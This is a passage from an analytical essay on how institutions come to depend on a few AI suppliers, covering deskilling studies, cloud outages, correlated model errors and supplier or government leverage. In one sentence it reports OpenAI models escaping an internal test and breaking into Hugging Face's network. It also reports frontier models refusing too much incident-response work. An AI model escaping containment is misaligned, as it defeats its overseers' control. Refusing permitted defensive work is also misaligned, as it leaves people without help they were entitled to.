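Reversing a redesign probably takes months. Managers have to restore the forms and the manual, then practice using them, ideally while they still employ people who can point out what the manual leaves out.

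The loss of staff is much harder to reverse. An institution can lose staff without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave. One of Rohde's examples is Salesforce, an American software company, which said that AI had reduced some of its hiring needs in engineering and customer service. The institution saves on wages, and its remaining staff may be glad to be rid of routine work, but juniors used to learn from that work. Fan cites economic models in which automating entry-level tasks deprives juniors of the chance to learn unwritten skills, and early studies that found less hiring of juniors at firms that had adopted AI. Those studies can't yet show a shortage of experts, which would appear only when the juniors who were never hired would have become senior.

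An institution can take many years to lose the ability to work without AI. Suppose a tenth of an agency's caseworkers leave each year, nobody replaces them, and the work the agency can do by hand falls in proportion. After $t$ years it has $0.9^t$ of its original manual capacity, which is 59% after five years, 35% after ten and 21% after fifteen. No single year's figures would look alarming, and the agency would have plenty of time to change course.

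Rebuilding the ability to work without AI would also be slow. If a caseworker needs three years of training, recruits can't contribute fully until their fourth year, and they need experienced colleagues to teach them. An agency that starts rebuilding after ten years has about a third of those colleagues left, and it also needs them for difficult claims.

### Do experts lose skills they already have?

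The best-known evidence that people's unaided skills decline after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system for detecting polyps, which they used in some examinations but not others. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Zhou summarises, compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

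Budzyń and colleagues found that experts' detection rate without AI fell by a fifth after three months of using it. Hospitals should be worried if AI caused the decline, but the study was observational, and the patients differed before and after in sex and in how many were sedated. The decline persisted after adjustment for several such differences, though others may remain. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so we can't tell whether they had become less skilled or had merely hurried on the days without AI. The average number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced adenomas did not change significantly. Sánchez classes the result as a "signal", a label for findings that rest on a single study or on a design open to confounding.

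A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

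| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before they first used it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results can be reconciled if any loss of skill is temporary. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations during the same months in which they were using AI for other examinations, while the Norwegians did theirs after they had stopped using it. This explanation is plausible, but the Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary learning might have hidden a decline, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the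 final phase. For the experienced group, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise.

Even a temporary loss would matter to a hospital that lost its AI overnight.

### Do learners acquire the skills at all?

The evidence about learners is stronger because researchers have assigned AI at random. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 17% lower and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

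Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how the programmers used the assistant. Four who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took just two and a half minutes longer. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been the ones who asked better questions. The trial lasted about an hour and concerned a new skill, so it can't show whether programmers forget what they already know, or whether the AI group would have caught up with a week's practice.

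In the first pilot study for this trial, 35% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about a quarter still did. An institution that schedules regular practice without AI may find that rule hard to enforce.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, came closer to simulating a cut-off. In their first experiment, some participants had an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 57% of those three and skipped 20%, while people who had never had AI solved 74% and skipped 11%. The researchers had excluded more people from the group without AI, which may have left that group with abler participants. A second experiment with 585 people corrected for this and found a smaller gap in problems solved, 71% against 77%, and no statistically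 significant difference in skipping.

Participants earned the same regardless of how well they performed, and the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes. The people without AI had also just practised on a dozen similar problems, so part of the gap may reflect missed practice rather than lost ability. Missed practice is still a problem for an institution that hopes juniors will learn on the job.

AI can also teach. Fan reviews trials by Bastani and colleagues, Barcaui, Contractor and Reyes, and Kumar and colleagues, whose results range from clear harm to clear benefit:

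| Trial | Participants | What the AI did | Later performance without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 school pupils in all | Gave answers to maths problems | 17% lower exam scores |
| Bastani and colleagues | The same trial | Gave hints instead | No detectable difference |
| Barcaui | 120 students | Helped without restriction | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
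| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people | Helped as users wished | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| Kumar and colleagues | 968 people | Coached their own attempts at empathic communication | 0.98 standard deviations higher |

The pattern suggests that people learn when the AI leaves some of the thinking to them, although Fan points out that no trial has randomly assigned how much of the thinking people do. Fan concludes that none of this evidence supports a claim about whole populations, in either direction.

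*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examined the later independent colonoscopy work of six endoscopists and found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. Differences in talent could easily explain the result in so small a group. Still, an institution that keeps hiring juniors could use AI to train them faster. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, the same model produced both the hints and the answers, with different instructions for each.

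### When nobody can check or take over

Checking an AI's work is difficult even for people who have lost no skill. Sánchez describes experiments in which people read mammograms much less accurately when the AI gave them a wrong suggestion, and in which bad advice from a model misled doctors trained to use AI. In a trial based on written cases, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently couldn't tell when to defer to it. If an institution's reviewers are also inexperienced, having them sign off on each decision may provide very little protection against the AI's errors.

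Taking over from AI requires enough people who can do the work. The closest thing to a public test came on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that each company gave a different explanation: Anthropic cited an infrastructure problem, OpenAI cited a routing error, and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, cited an outage at its Memphis computing centre. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

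Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* that programmers working with AI agents during the three-hour morning outage couldn't switch to another agent, because the obvious alternatives had failed too. Reports of the outage don't say how any hospital or benefits agency coped, and most offices could wait three hours. An outage of three weeks would show whether staff could do the work without AI.

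An institution that fails such a test has few good ways to recover. It can recruit experienced people, if other institutions have kept any, or train new ones with the AI's help once the service returns. Either way, its managers may no longer know enough to tell whether the recruits are competent, and it has to keep using the AI in the meantime.

### Software as the most advanced case

Software development has moved further toward dependence on AI than any other kind of work with good public figures. Rohde cites Anthropic's report that AI wrote about 90% of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic later reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of code contributions across the company in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer's daily contribution was over 45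 times what it had been in 2024. These are one company's figures about its own product, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work.

Redesigning work around AI can put manual work out of reach even for people who have kept their skills. Suppose an engineer can read code carefully ten times as fast as engineers wrote it in 2024. Even if that engineer did nothing but read, they could check at most 22% of the code contributed in their name. Automated tests and other AI systems would have to check the rest. These may well catch more errors than a tired human would, but if the AI that wrote the code also wrote the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

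Most senior engineers learned to program before AI could do it for them, like the first generation of operators in Bainbridge's paper. If Claude disappeared tomorrow, Anthropic's engineers could presumably still write software, though only a small fraction of what they now produce. Their successors might not be able to write even that much. Oh and colleagues interviewed a junior developer who called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug" and blamed his habit of copying code from the AI without understanding it.

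### Does it matter if people lose obsolete skills?

Societies have lost many skills without regretting it. Few office workers today can quickly divide large numbers by hand, and pupils who no longer spend hours practising long division can learn something else. If AI does a job better than people, it seems wasteful to keep training people for it.

Having staff practise without AI can also harm the public. A meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials, cited by Zhou, found that doctors detected adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. On those figures, a hospital that turned its AI off one day a week to keep its doctors in practice would miss adenomas in about eight more of every hundred patients it examined that day. The harm might be smaller with experienced doctors, whom AI did not help in the Norwegian trial.

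Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, reply that calculators are a special case. A calculator is highly reliable, it replaces a narrow skill, and its errors usually do little harm. Language models make mistakes across a wide range of tasks, and people who hand over their reasoning and judgement to them may lose abilities they need for everything else. This is a good argument for now, but the part about accuracy weakens as the models improve. If AI became as dependable at judging disability claims as a calculator is at division, it would be hard to object to its use on grounds of accuracy.

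One difference between AI and a pocket calculator is that somebody can withdraw the AI. A calculator keeps working whatever its manufacturer does, but most institutions reach their AI through a supplier's data centre. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis by Ookla of user complaints about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Ookla counted a disruption whenever complaints about one service exceeded ten times its usual daily number. It found six disruptions in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them at Claude. Growth in the number of users probably explains some of the increase, since more people complain about the same fault. But these interruptions were frequent even though no supplier or government intended them.

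The other difference is whether anyone keeps the skill to check the tool. Anyone can test a calculator against another calculator, and mathematicians still understand why long division works. There is no such test for judging whether a claimant is fit to work. If every expert has learned the standard from the AI, nobody can notice that the standard has drifted.

The comparison with hand calculation holds for some uses of AI. A hospital that transcribes appointments with an open-weight model on its own computers, and whose doctors read the notes while they still remember the appointment, can probably let its typists go. But if a benefits agency rents an AI from a supplier to decide claims, a few experts checking a sample of decisions might be enough to catch a faulty model, but they couldn't process the claims themselves. The agency can let the rest of its staff forget how to process claims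 only if it has some other way to replace the AI within days.

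## Why many institutions end up with the same few suppliers

An agency that loses its AI system could try to replace it with another company's. For this to work within days, the second company needs spare computing capacity, the agency needs a quick way to move its work across, and whatever stopped the first system must not have stopped the second. These conditions are all less likely to hold when thousands of institutions use the same few suppliers. Nobody had to plan this concentration, which comes from the economics of building AI and from buyers who mostly have good reasons for their choices.

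### Training costs and scarce chips

A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers it serves. Suppose a model costs £2 billion to train and £1 million a year to serve to each customer. To recover its costs within a year, a developer with 100 customers has to charge each of them £21 million, while one with 10,000 customers can charge £1.2 million. The larger developer can therefore undercut the smaller one and still have money left for its next model.

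The real sums are much larger. The five biggest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasters expected them to spend $660 billion in 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets* by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy. Only part of this money goes into training models, but few newcomers could raise even a small fraction of it.

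A newcomer with enough money may still struggle to get chips. The OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) describes a supply chain with very few companies at each step. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed to print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and Nvidia designs over 80% of the graphics processing units used for AI. New factories take years to build, so supply can't quickly follow a jump in demand. Nvidia also has an advantage in software because programmers have written much of the world's AI code for its CUDA platform, and a rival's chip has to be good enough to justify adapting that code.

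Developers often get computing power through a partnership with a cloud company. Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon Web Services its primary training partner. According to the same OECD study, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported in January 2025 that such partnerships could affect access to computing and engineers and make it more expensive for the developer to move to another cloud. The partnerships have also kept some developers in business as rivals to the cloud companies' own models, so the market might not have more competitors without the partnerships.

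### The cost of switching

Once an institution has chosen a supplier, switching to another takes a lot of work. A benefits agency may have stored its files and years of caseworkers' corrections in the supplier's cloud. Engineers have connected the agency's payment and identity systems to the supplier's product. Caseworkers have learned which claims the AI tends to misread, and a new system will misread different ones. Security staff also have to test and approve the new system before it can access any medical files.

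Security approval favours large suppliers in particular. Reviewing a small company's system may take as much work as reviewing a large one's, and the large company has probably passed similar reviews elsewhere. Wraight reports that in the Bank of England's 2026 survey of financial firms, 40% of respondents named information security and operational resilience as a major constraint on using outside AI. Some 54% had difficulty applying their usual checks to suppliers' models, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and on contract terms. A firm that can't properly inspect a new model has a reason to stay with one it already uses.

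The agency in the earlier example pays £26 million a year for its AI. If a rival offered the same service for 20% less, the agency would save £5.2 million a year. But if moving cost £15 million, the agency would need almost three years to recover that money, and by then the old supplier may well have matched the price. In its work on AI markets, the OECD finds that a model usually stays among the best available at its price for only a few months, which makes a long migration to it hard to justify. So rapid turnover among the leading models doesn't mean that institutions change suppliers nearly as often.

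### Bundling and imitation

Institutions often find it easiest to buy AI through a contract they already have. A hospital that rents computing from Microsoft, Amazon or Google may be able to add a model to the same bill without running a new tender or moving its data out of a cloud that its security staff have approved. Suppliers can also bundle products, which means selling them together on terms that make buying them separately less attractive.

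*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 43% of the traditional financial institutions surveyed used Microsoft's cloud, compared with 19% of fintechs, younger companies that sell financial services through software. The traditional institutions were less likely than fintechs to use models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Amazon, but more likely to use Microsoft's own models (24% against 15%). Bundling would produce this pattern, but so would a preference for Microsoft.

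A bundle can also be the better product. In the 1970s, rivals accused IBM of tying memory to its processors, and a US court sided with IBM because the combination was technically superior. A hospital may be safer using a model that runs inside its existing cloud than sending patients' records to another company.

Institutions also copy one another. An agency buying AI for the first time may know little about the technology, but it can see what neighbouring agencies bought. If two of them chose the same supplier, a third has some reason to think they knew something, and if it buys from that supplier too, a fourth has more. Economists call this an information cascade. It can start from one or two careless choices, because later buyers can't tell how carefully the early ones compared suppliers. A manager who makes the same choice as other agencies can also point to them in defence if the system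 fails.

There is little direct evidence that AI buyers copy each other. In the Cambridge survey, 69% of the 615 organisations that answered used OpenAI's models. They might have copied each other, but they might also have tested several models and preferred OpenAI's, or chosen them because their staff already knew ChatGPT from home.

### How concentrated each layer is

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a descendant of the measure in Hirschman's 1945 book. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in percentages. If four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10, the index is:

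$$40^2 + 30^2 + 20^2 + 10^2 = 3{,}000$$

A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten companies with equal market shares score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score, which is 3.3 in this example. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

Published figures for AI rarely give every company's market share, so we can't calculate the concentration index exactly, but we can calculate its lowest possible value. If three companies together hold 60% of a market, the index is lowest when each has 20% and all the others are tiny, which gives 1,200.

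| Layer | Share | Year | Lowest possible index | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing the finest circuits | ASML, 100% | 2025 | 10,000 | OECD |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC, 90% | 2024 | 8,100 | OECD |
| Graphics processing units for AI | Nvidia, over 80% | 2025 | 6,400 | OECD |
| Cloud, worldwide | Top three, over 60% | 2025 | 1,200 | OECD |
| Cloud and computing, UK finance | Top three, 79% | 2026 | 2,080 | DIGIT |
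| Models, finance worldwide | Top five, over 80% | 2026 | 1,280 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Models, UK finance | Top three, 44% | 2024 | 645 | Bank of England |
| Data, UK finance | Top three, 33% | 2024 | 363 | Bank of England |

These numbers are rougher than they look. Several of the OECD's shares are press estimates. The figures for finance count reported relationships or uses, not money, so a bank that spends £50 million with one model supplier and £5,000 with another may count equally for both. The true index could also be far above the minimum, especially for the cloud, where the three leaders differ in size.

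Even so, the differences between layers are too large to be explained by how they were measured. A finance ministry that looked only at models could overestimate how much choice its banks have, because most of those models run on a few companies' clouds and nearly all of them need chips from the same factories. TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that its technology went into 99% of the world's AI accelerators, the chips that do most AI computing. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have designed their own chips, which can reduce their need for Nvidia but does little to reduce their need for TSMC.

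Chip manufacturing is more concentrated than cloud computing, but the cloud is more likely to cause a sudden failure. A benefits agency would notice within minutes if its cloud service stopped. If TSMC's factories stopped, existing data centres would keep running, and the agency would probably notice only months later, when suppliers raised prices or refused to take on more work.

### Two suppliers that fail together

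Suppose an agency contracts with two AI suppliers so that one can cover for the other. Each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together 1% of 1% of the time, which is 0.01%, or about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose both suppliers need the same cloud, and the cloud is down 0.5% of the time. Whenever it stops, both suppliers stop, so the agency has no AI for at least 44 hours a year, 50 times as long as before. If $c$ is the share of time the cloud is down, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the remaining time when each supplier is down through its own faults, the agency has no AI for this share of the year:

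$$c + (1 - c)\,p_1 p_2$$

With $c$ at 0.5% and both suppliers at 1%, the agency is without AI 0.51% of the time. Nearly all of that comes from cloud outages, so adding a third or fourth supplier on the same cloud would hardly help. Moving one of the two suppliers to another, equally reliable cloud would cut the agency's time without AI to about two hours a year.

The agency might never discover this problem, because it signed separate contracts with two companies and neither contract has to specify where the models run. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a workshop on the subject, convened by the Bank in February 2026, which examined how little firms can see of a model's design, changes in performance and update schedule. Regulators may see no more than the firms do. The Cambridge study found that only a fraction of financial regulators collect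 data on the outside AI that firms depend on, and nearly half had no plans to start within two years. Wraight reports that Nikhil Rathi, who heads Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, has warned that when thousands of firms share providers, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system".

Suppliers may not fail independently even if they don't share a cloud. When a large supplier fails, its customers all turn to the others at once, and those suppliers may not have enough computing capacity for everyone.

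### The outages of October and November 2025

Pendleton and colleagues write that several large cloud outages have borne out warnings they gave in January 2024. One of the largest began in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia and disrupted services around the world on 20 October 2025.

According to Amazon, the outage began with a database service called DynamoDB. Two automated programs that maintained the service's internet address interfered with each other and left the address blank. Other software, including much of Amazon's own, could no longer find the database. Engineers restored the address within about three hours, but by then other Amazon services had failed as a result, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

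A database fault in Virginia prevented some customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland in Britain from reaching their accounts and caused problems with the British tax authority's website. The messaging services Signal and Snapchat, the American payment app Venmo and Perplexity's AI search service also went down. A British bank might reasonably have assumed that a fault in Virginia wouldn't affect it.

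A shorter outage four weeks later was more like the case of the agency with two AI suppliers. Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites. On 18 November an oversized configuration file crashed some of its software, and for several hours many people couldn't reach ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, but an office that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both. Customers who reached the models by another route, such as a cloud company's own connection, may have been unaffected. So an institution has to check which services its connection to a model depends on, as well as where the model runs.

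The September 2026 outage that stopped ChatGPT, Claude and Grok may have had no common cause, but an institution that lost all three would have faced the same disruption either way.

### When different models make the same mistakes

Institutions can fail together even when every system is running, if their models all make the same mistake. Such failures can be harder to notice than an outage. Researchers call the shared use of one model, or of very similar ones, algorithmic monoculture.

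*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, presents a mathematical model of two employers who each hire one person from the same pool. An algorithm ranks the candidates more accurately than either employer could alone, so each does better by using it. But if both use it, the second employer takes whoever is next on the same list. Using its own judgement, that employer would sometimes have spotted a strong candidate whom the algorithm had wrongly placed near the bottom. The paper shows that the two employers can end up with worse hires overall than if both had used their own, less accurate judgement, even though neither made a mistake in choosing the algorithm.

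People subject to these decisions may care more about how the errors are distributed. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 5% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, one good applicant in 8,000 is rejected by all three. If they all use the same model, one in 20 is. The number of wrongful rejections is the same, but in the second case they all fall on the same people, who can't borrow from any of the three. For the same reason, an appeal is worth little if the office that hears it uses the model that refused the claim.

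Monoculture can help some applicants. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Peng and Garg in which a shared assessment helped applicants in markets such as hiring find realistic matches, but also made outcomes less predictable for those at higher risk of rejection.

Institutions that choose different models avoid monoculture only if those models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 language models. When two models both got an answer wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them to different designs. Essential institutions are most likely to buy these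 large, accurate models. All of the models tested are now at least a year and a half old, so today's figures may differ.

Using several copies of one model as a panel adds very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how closely the errors of such copies matched on 50 yes-or-no questions. The average correlation was 0.68, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the copies always fail on the same questions. If $N$ copies have correlation $\rho$, they are worth about this many independent forecasters:

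$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones. In a simulated market, ten copies together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time. The correlations ranged from 0.59 for a Llama model to 0.83 for one from Mistral, so using copies to check each other works even less well for some models than for others. A bank that has a second copy of its fraud model review the first one's decisions is paying for a review that mostly repeats the first copy's judgment.

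Monoculture is harder to measure than these numbers suggest. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any measurement depends on what the researcher counts as independence and on which models and questions are compared. Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 82% of them even if their errors are unrelated. And if ten questions in a hundred are so hard that every model fails them, two models that miss only those ten will make exactly the same errors, perhaps only because the questions are hard.

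This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how alike AI models are, but it matters less to an institution that wants a backup or a second opinion. If two models fail on the same claims, the claimants are just as badly off whether or not the claims were difficult. The agency could test for shared failures by running both models on a few thousand old claims whose correct outcomes it knows and counting the ones both get wrong.

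### Why competition helps only partly

Falling prices are the strongest evidence against the view that a few suppliers are entrenched. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Suppliers whose customers could not leave would have had much less reason to cut prices so far. Over the same period, the number of companies developing such models rose from 9 to 47. Eight developers now offer a model that is the best available at its price, up from two about three years earlier. These developers give new buyers real alternatives, which reduce dependence in Emerson's theory.

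AI agents process far more text per task than chatbots do, so an institution's bill may not fall even when models get cheaper. And if competing suppliers cut their prices, an institution that runs its whole claims process on one supplier's product would need a year to switch, so it gains little unless its own supplier cuts prices too.

Many institutions already use several models. In the Cambridge survey, financial firms that used any foundation model named an average of nearly three developers. That is better than relying on one, but a bank might use one model to write code and another to answer customers, with neither set up to replace the other.

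Open-weight models reduce dependence further, because a supplier can't switch off a copy that the institution already holds. CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from a Brussels research centre on regulation, argues that barriers to entry are falling as developers adapt such models instead of training their own. It adds that smaller cloud companies may gain customers as the work shifts from training models to adapting and running them, but warns that some developers are becoming more dependent on the large models they start from. In the Cambridge survey, 15% of financial firms used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes its weights.

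The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, a delay that a benefits agency could probably tolerate. Where the model runs is often a bigger problem, because an open-weight model on a rented cloud stops working if the cloud does. Some institutions have their own machines, including 35% of the traditional financial institutions in the Cambridge survey, but not all of those machines could run a large model.

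Financial firms don't expect competition to solve the problem soon. In the Bank of England's survey, 40% rated their dependence on critical outside suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within one to three years.

An agency that kept an open-weight model on its own computers and regularly tested it on real claims would probably have kept working through both of the 2025 outages, but it would have had to pay for machines that sit idle most of the year. If every agency kept the same free model for emergencies, they would all make the same mistakes when they used it.

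## How suppliers and governments can use this dependence

An agency that can replace its AI within days has little to fear from its supplier, but most institutions can't. The supplier can use their dependence by withdrawing the AI, letting the service get worse, raising the price, setting conditions on what customers do with it, studying what they send through it, or changing the answers it gives. A government with authority over the supplier can press it to do any of these things.

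Some of these uses are much easier to notice than others. A benefits agency would notice within minutes if its AI were cut off, but it might never find out that the AI had become slightly stricter with claimants.

### Withdrawing the AI or making it worse

A supplier that wants higher fees or political support usually gains more by threatening a cut-off than by carrying it out. An agency that might lose its AI will pay to keep it, but once the AI is off, the agency has a strong reason to spend that money on a replacement. A government that thinks a model is dangerous wants it off, so it has less reason to stop at a threat.

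A supplier can also keep the service running but degrade it. It might lower usage limits, delay access to new models or run a cheaper model under the same name. Suppose the agency's AI gets 2% of its 100,000 weekly claims wrong, and the supplier saves money by using less computing on each claim. If the error rate rises to 4%, another 2,000 claimants a week receive a wrong decision, and the agency might learn of it only months later, from appeals.

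Such a decline can be hard to detect. In August 2025, three accidental faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic reported that the faults overlapped and its routine tests missed them, so it didn't fix them all until September. Since Anthropic's engineers needed weeks to trace these faults, a customer would struggle to prove that a supplier had made its model worse on purpose.

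### Raising prices and setting conditions

The benefits agency in the earlier example pays £26 million a year, and moving to another supplier would cost it £15 million. Suppose a rival would charge the same yearly price. If the agency looks three years ahead, its present supplier can charge up to £5 million a year more, or 19%, before moving becomes cheaper. The most a supplier can add to its yearly price is the cost of moving divided by the number of years over which the customer is willing to recover that cost. The limit would be £1.5 million for an agency that plans ten years ahead, and perhaps £15 million for one that budgets a single year at a time. The real limits are higher, because an agency will also pay to spare its claimants weeks of disruption.

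Customers of VMware, whose software lets one physical computer act as many, say that something like this happened to them. Broadcom bought VMware in 2023 and moved its customers from permanent licences to subscriptions. AT&T sued Broadcom in 2024 and complained of a proposed annual price increase of 1,050%. The companies later settled. There is little evidence so far of AI suppliers doing the same to institutions, perhaps because most institutions have only recently come to depend on them.

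Suppliers also restrict how their AI is used. They publish policies that forbid certain uses, train their models to refuse some requests, and run separate software that blocks others. Many of these restrictions protect the public, but they let a company decide what hospitals and elected governments may do with tools they need.

Rules that suppliers design to stop hackers can also hinder people responding to a break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Five Democratic senators wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that Hugging Face had to rely on a Chinese model to investigate, because American frontier models refused too much of the work.

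### Observing customers and steering their decisions

Institutions send their AI suppliers medical files, draft policies and descriptions of weaknesses in their software. Suppliers have good reasons to keep some of this material. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it kept customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. It acknowledged that the policy had "real costs for us with customers".

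A government may want the same material. The US government later restored access to Fable 5 on conditions that included Anthropic reporting malicious activity to it (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Few people would object to a company reporting criminals, but a bank outside the US that uses AI to test its own defences can look a lot like an attacker. Reporting it might reveal the bank's weaknesses to the US government.

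Steering is the hardest use of power to notice. Somebody has to choose how each model handles claims with incomplete medical evidence. Suppose that in 4% of the agency's claims the evidence is so balanced that caseworkers follow whatever the AI suggests. If the supplier changes the model so that its suggestion switches from award to refusal in half of those cases, 2,000 more people a week are refused. The agency's overall refusal rate rises by two percentage points, which managers might put down to a change in who is applying.

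Experiments suggest that such steering can work on people who think they are making up their own minds. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those people were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it. A short essay about social media has much lower stakes than a disability claim, and a trained caseworker may be harder to sway.

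A supplier can also lose control of its defaults. In May 2025, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions that the chatbot receives with every question. Users noticed because the remarks were out of place, but they would have been much slower to notice a change in how strictly Grok judged medical evidence.

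### Farrell and Newman on the hubs of networks

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments gain power from networks that companies built for profit. Networks that carry money and information tend to grow around a few hubs, because a newcomer gains most by joining a hub that many others already use. A government with authority over a hub can shut others out of the network, which Farrell and Newman call the "chokepoint effect". It can also collect the information that passes through the hub. They call this the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could watch every inmate.

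One of their main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. A group of banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared having to depend on a system owned by a single New York bank. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In 2012 the European Union, pressed by the United States, required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, which made it very hard for them to send or receive money abroad. Its founders had wanted cheaper and safer messages and had not planned for it to enforce foreign policy.

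In Hirschman's account, Germany had power over Bulgaria because it bought Bulgaria's exports. But a government with a hub can harm even institutions that do almost no business with its country.

Farrell and Newman argue that to use a hub, a government needs suitable laws and agencies as well as authority over it. They found that the United States could collect a great deal of information from the internet, much of which passes through American companies, but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off. The SWIFT cooperative was on EU territory, but the EU's financial regulators were too fragmented to use it unless every member state agreed.

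The United States clearly has authority over the hubs of AI, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the three largest cloud companies are all American. Until 2026 it was less clear whether it could legally cut off foreign users. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, but in three opinions issued between 2009 and 2014 it said that using software remotely is not an export. The law firm Mayer Brown adds, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought existing law didn't cover it. In June 2026 the department nevertheless acted as if existing law covered remote access.

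Farrell and Newman also describe the limits of this power. Oil has so many sellers that no government can control the market from a single point. Open-weight models make AI a little more like oil, but the chips needed to run them still come from very few companies.

### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was available to the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while only a small group of cybersecurity partners received Mythos. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for companies to show their most capable models to the government before release. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic told the news site Axios the company had notified the government of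 its plans several times and heard no objection.

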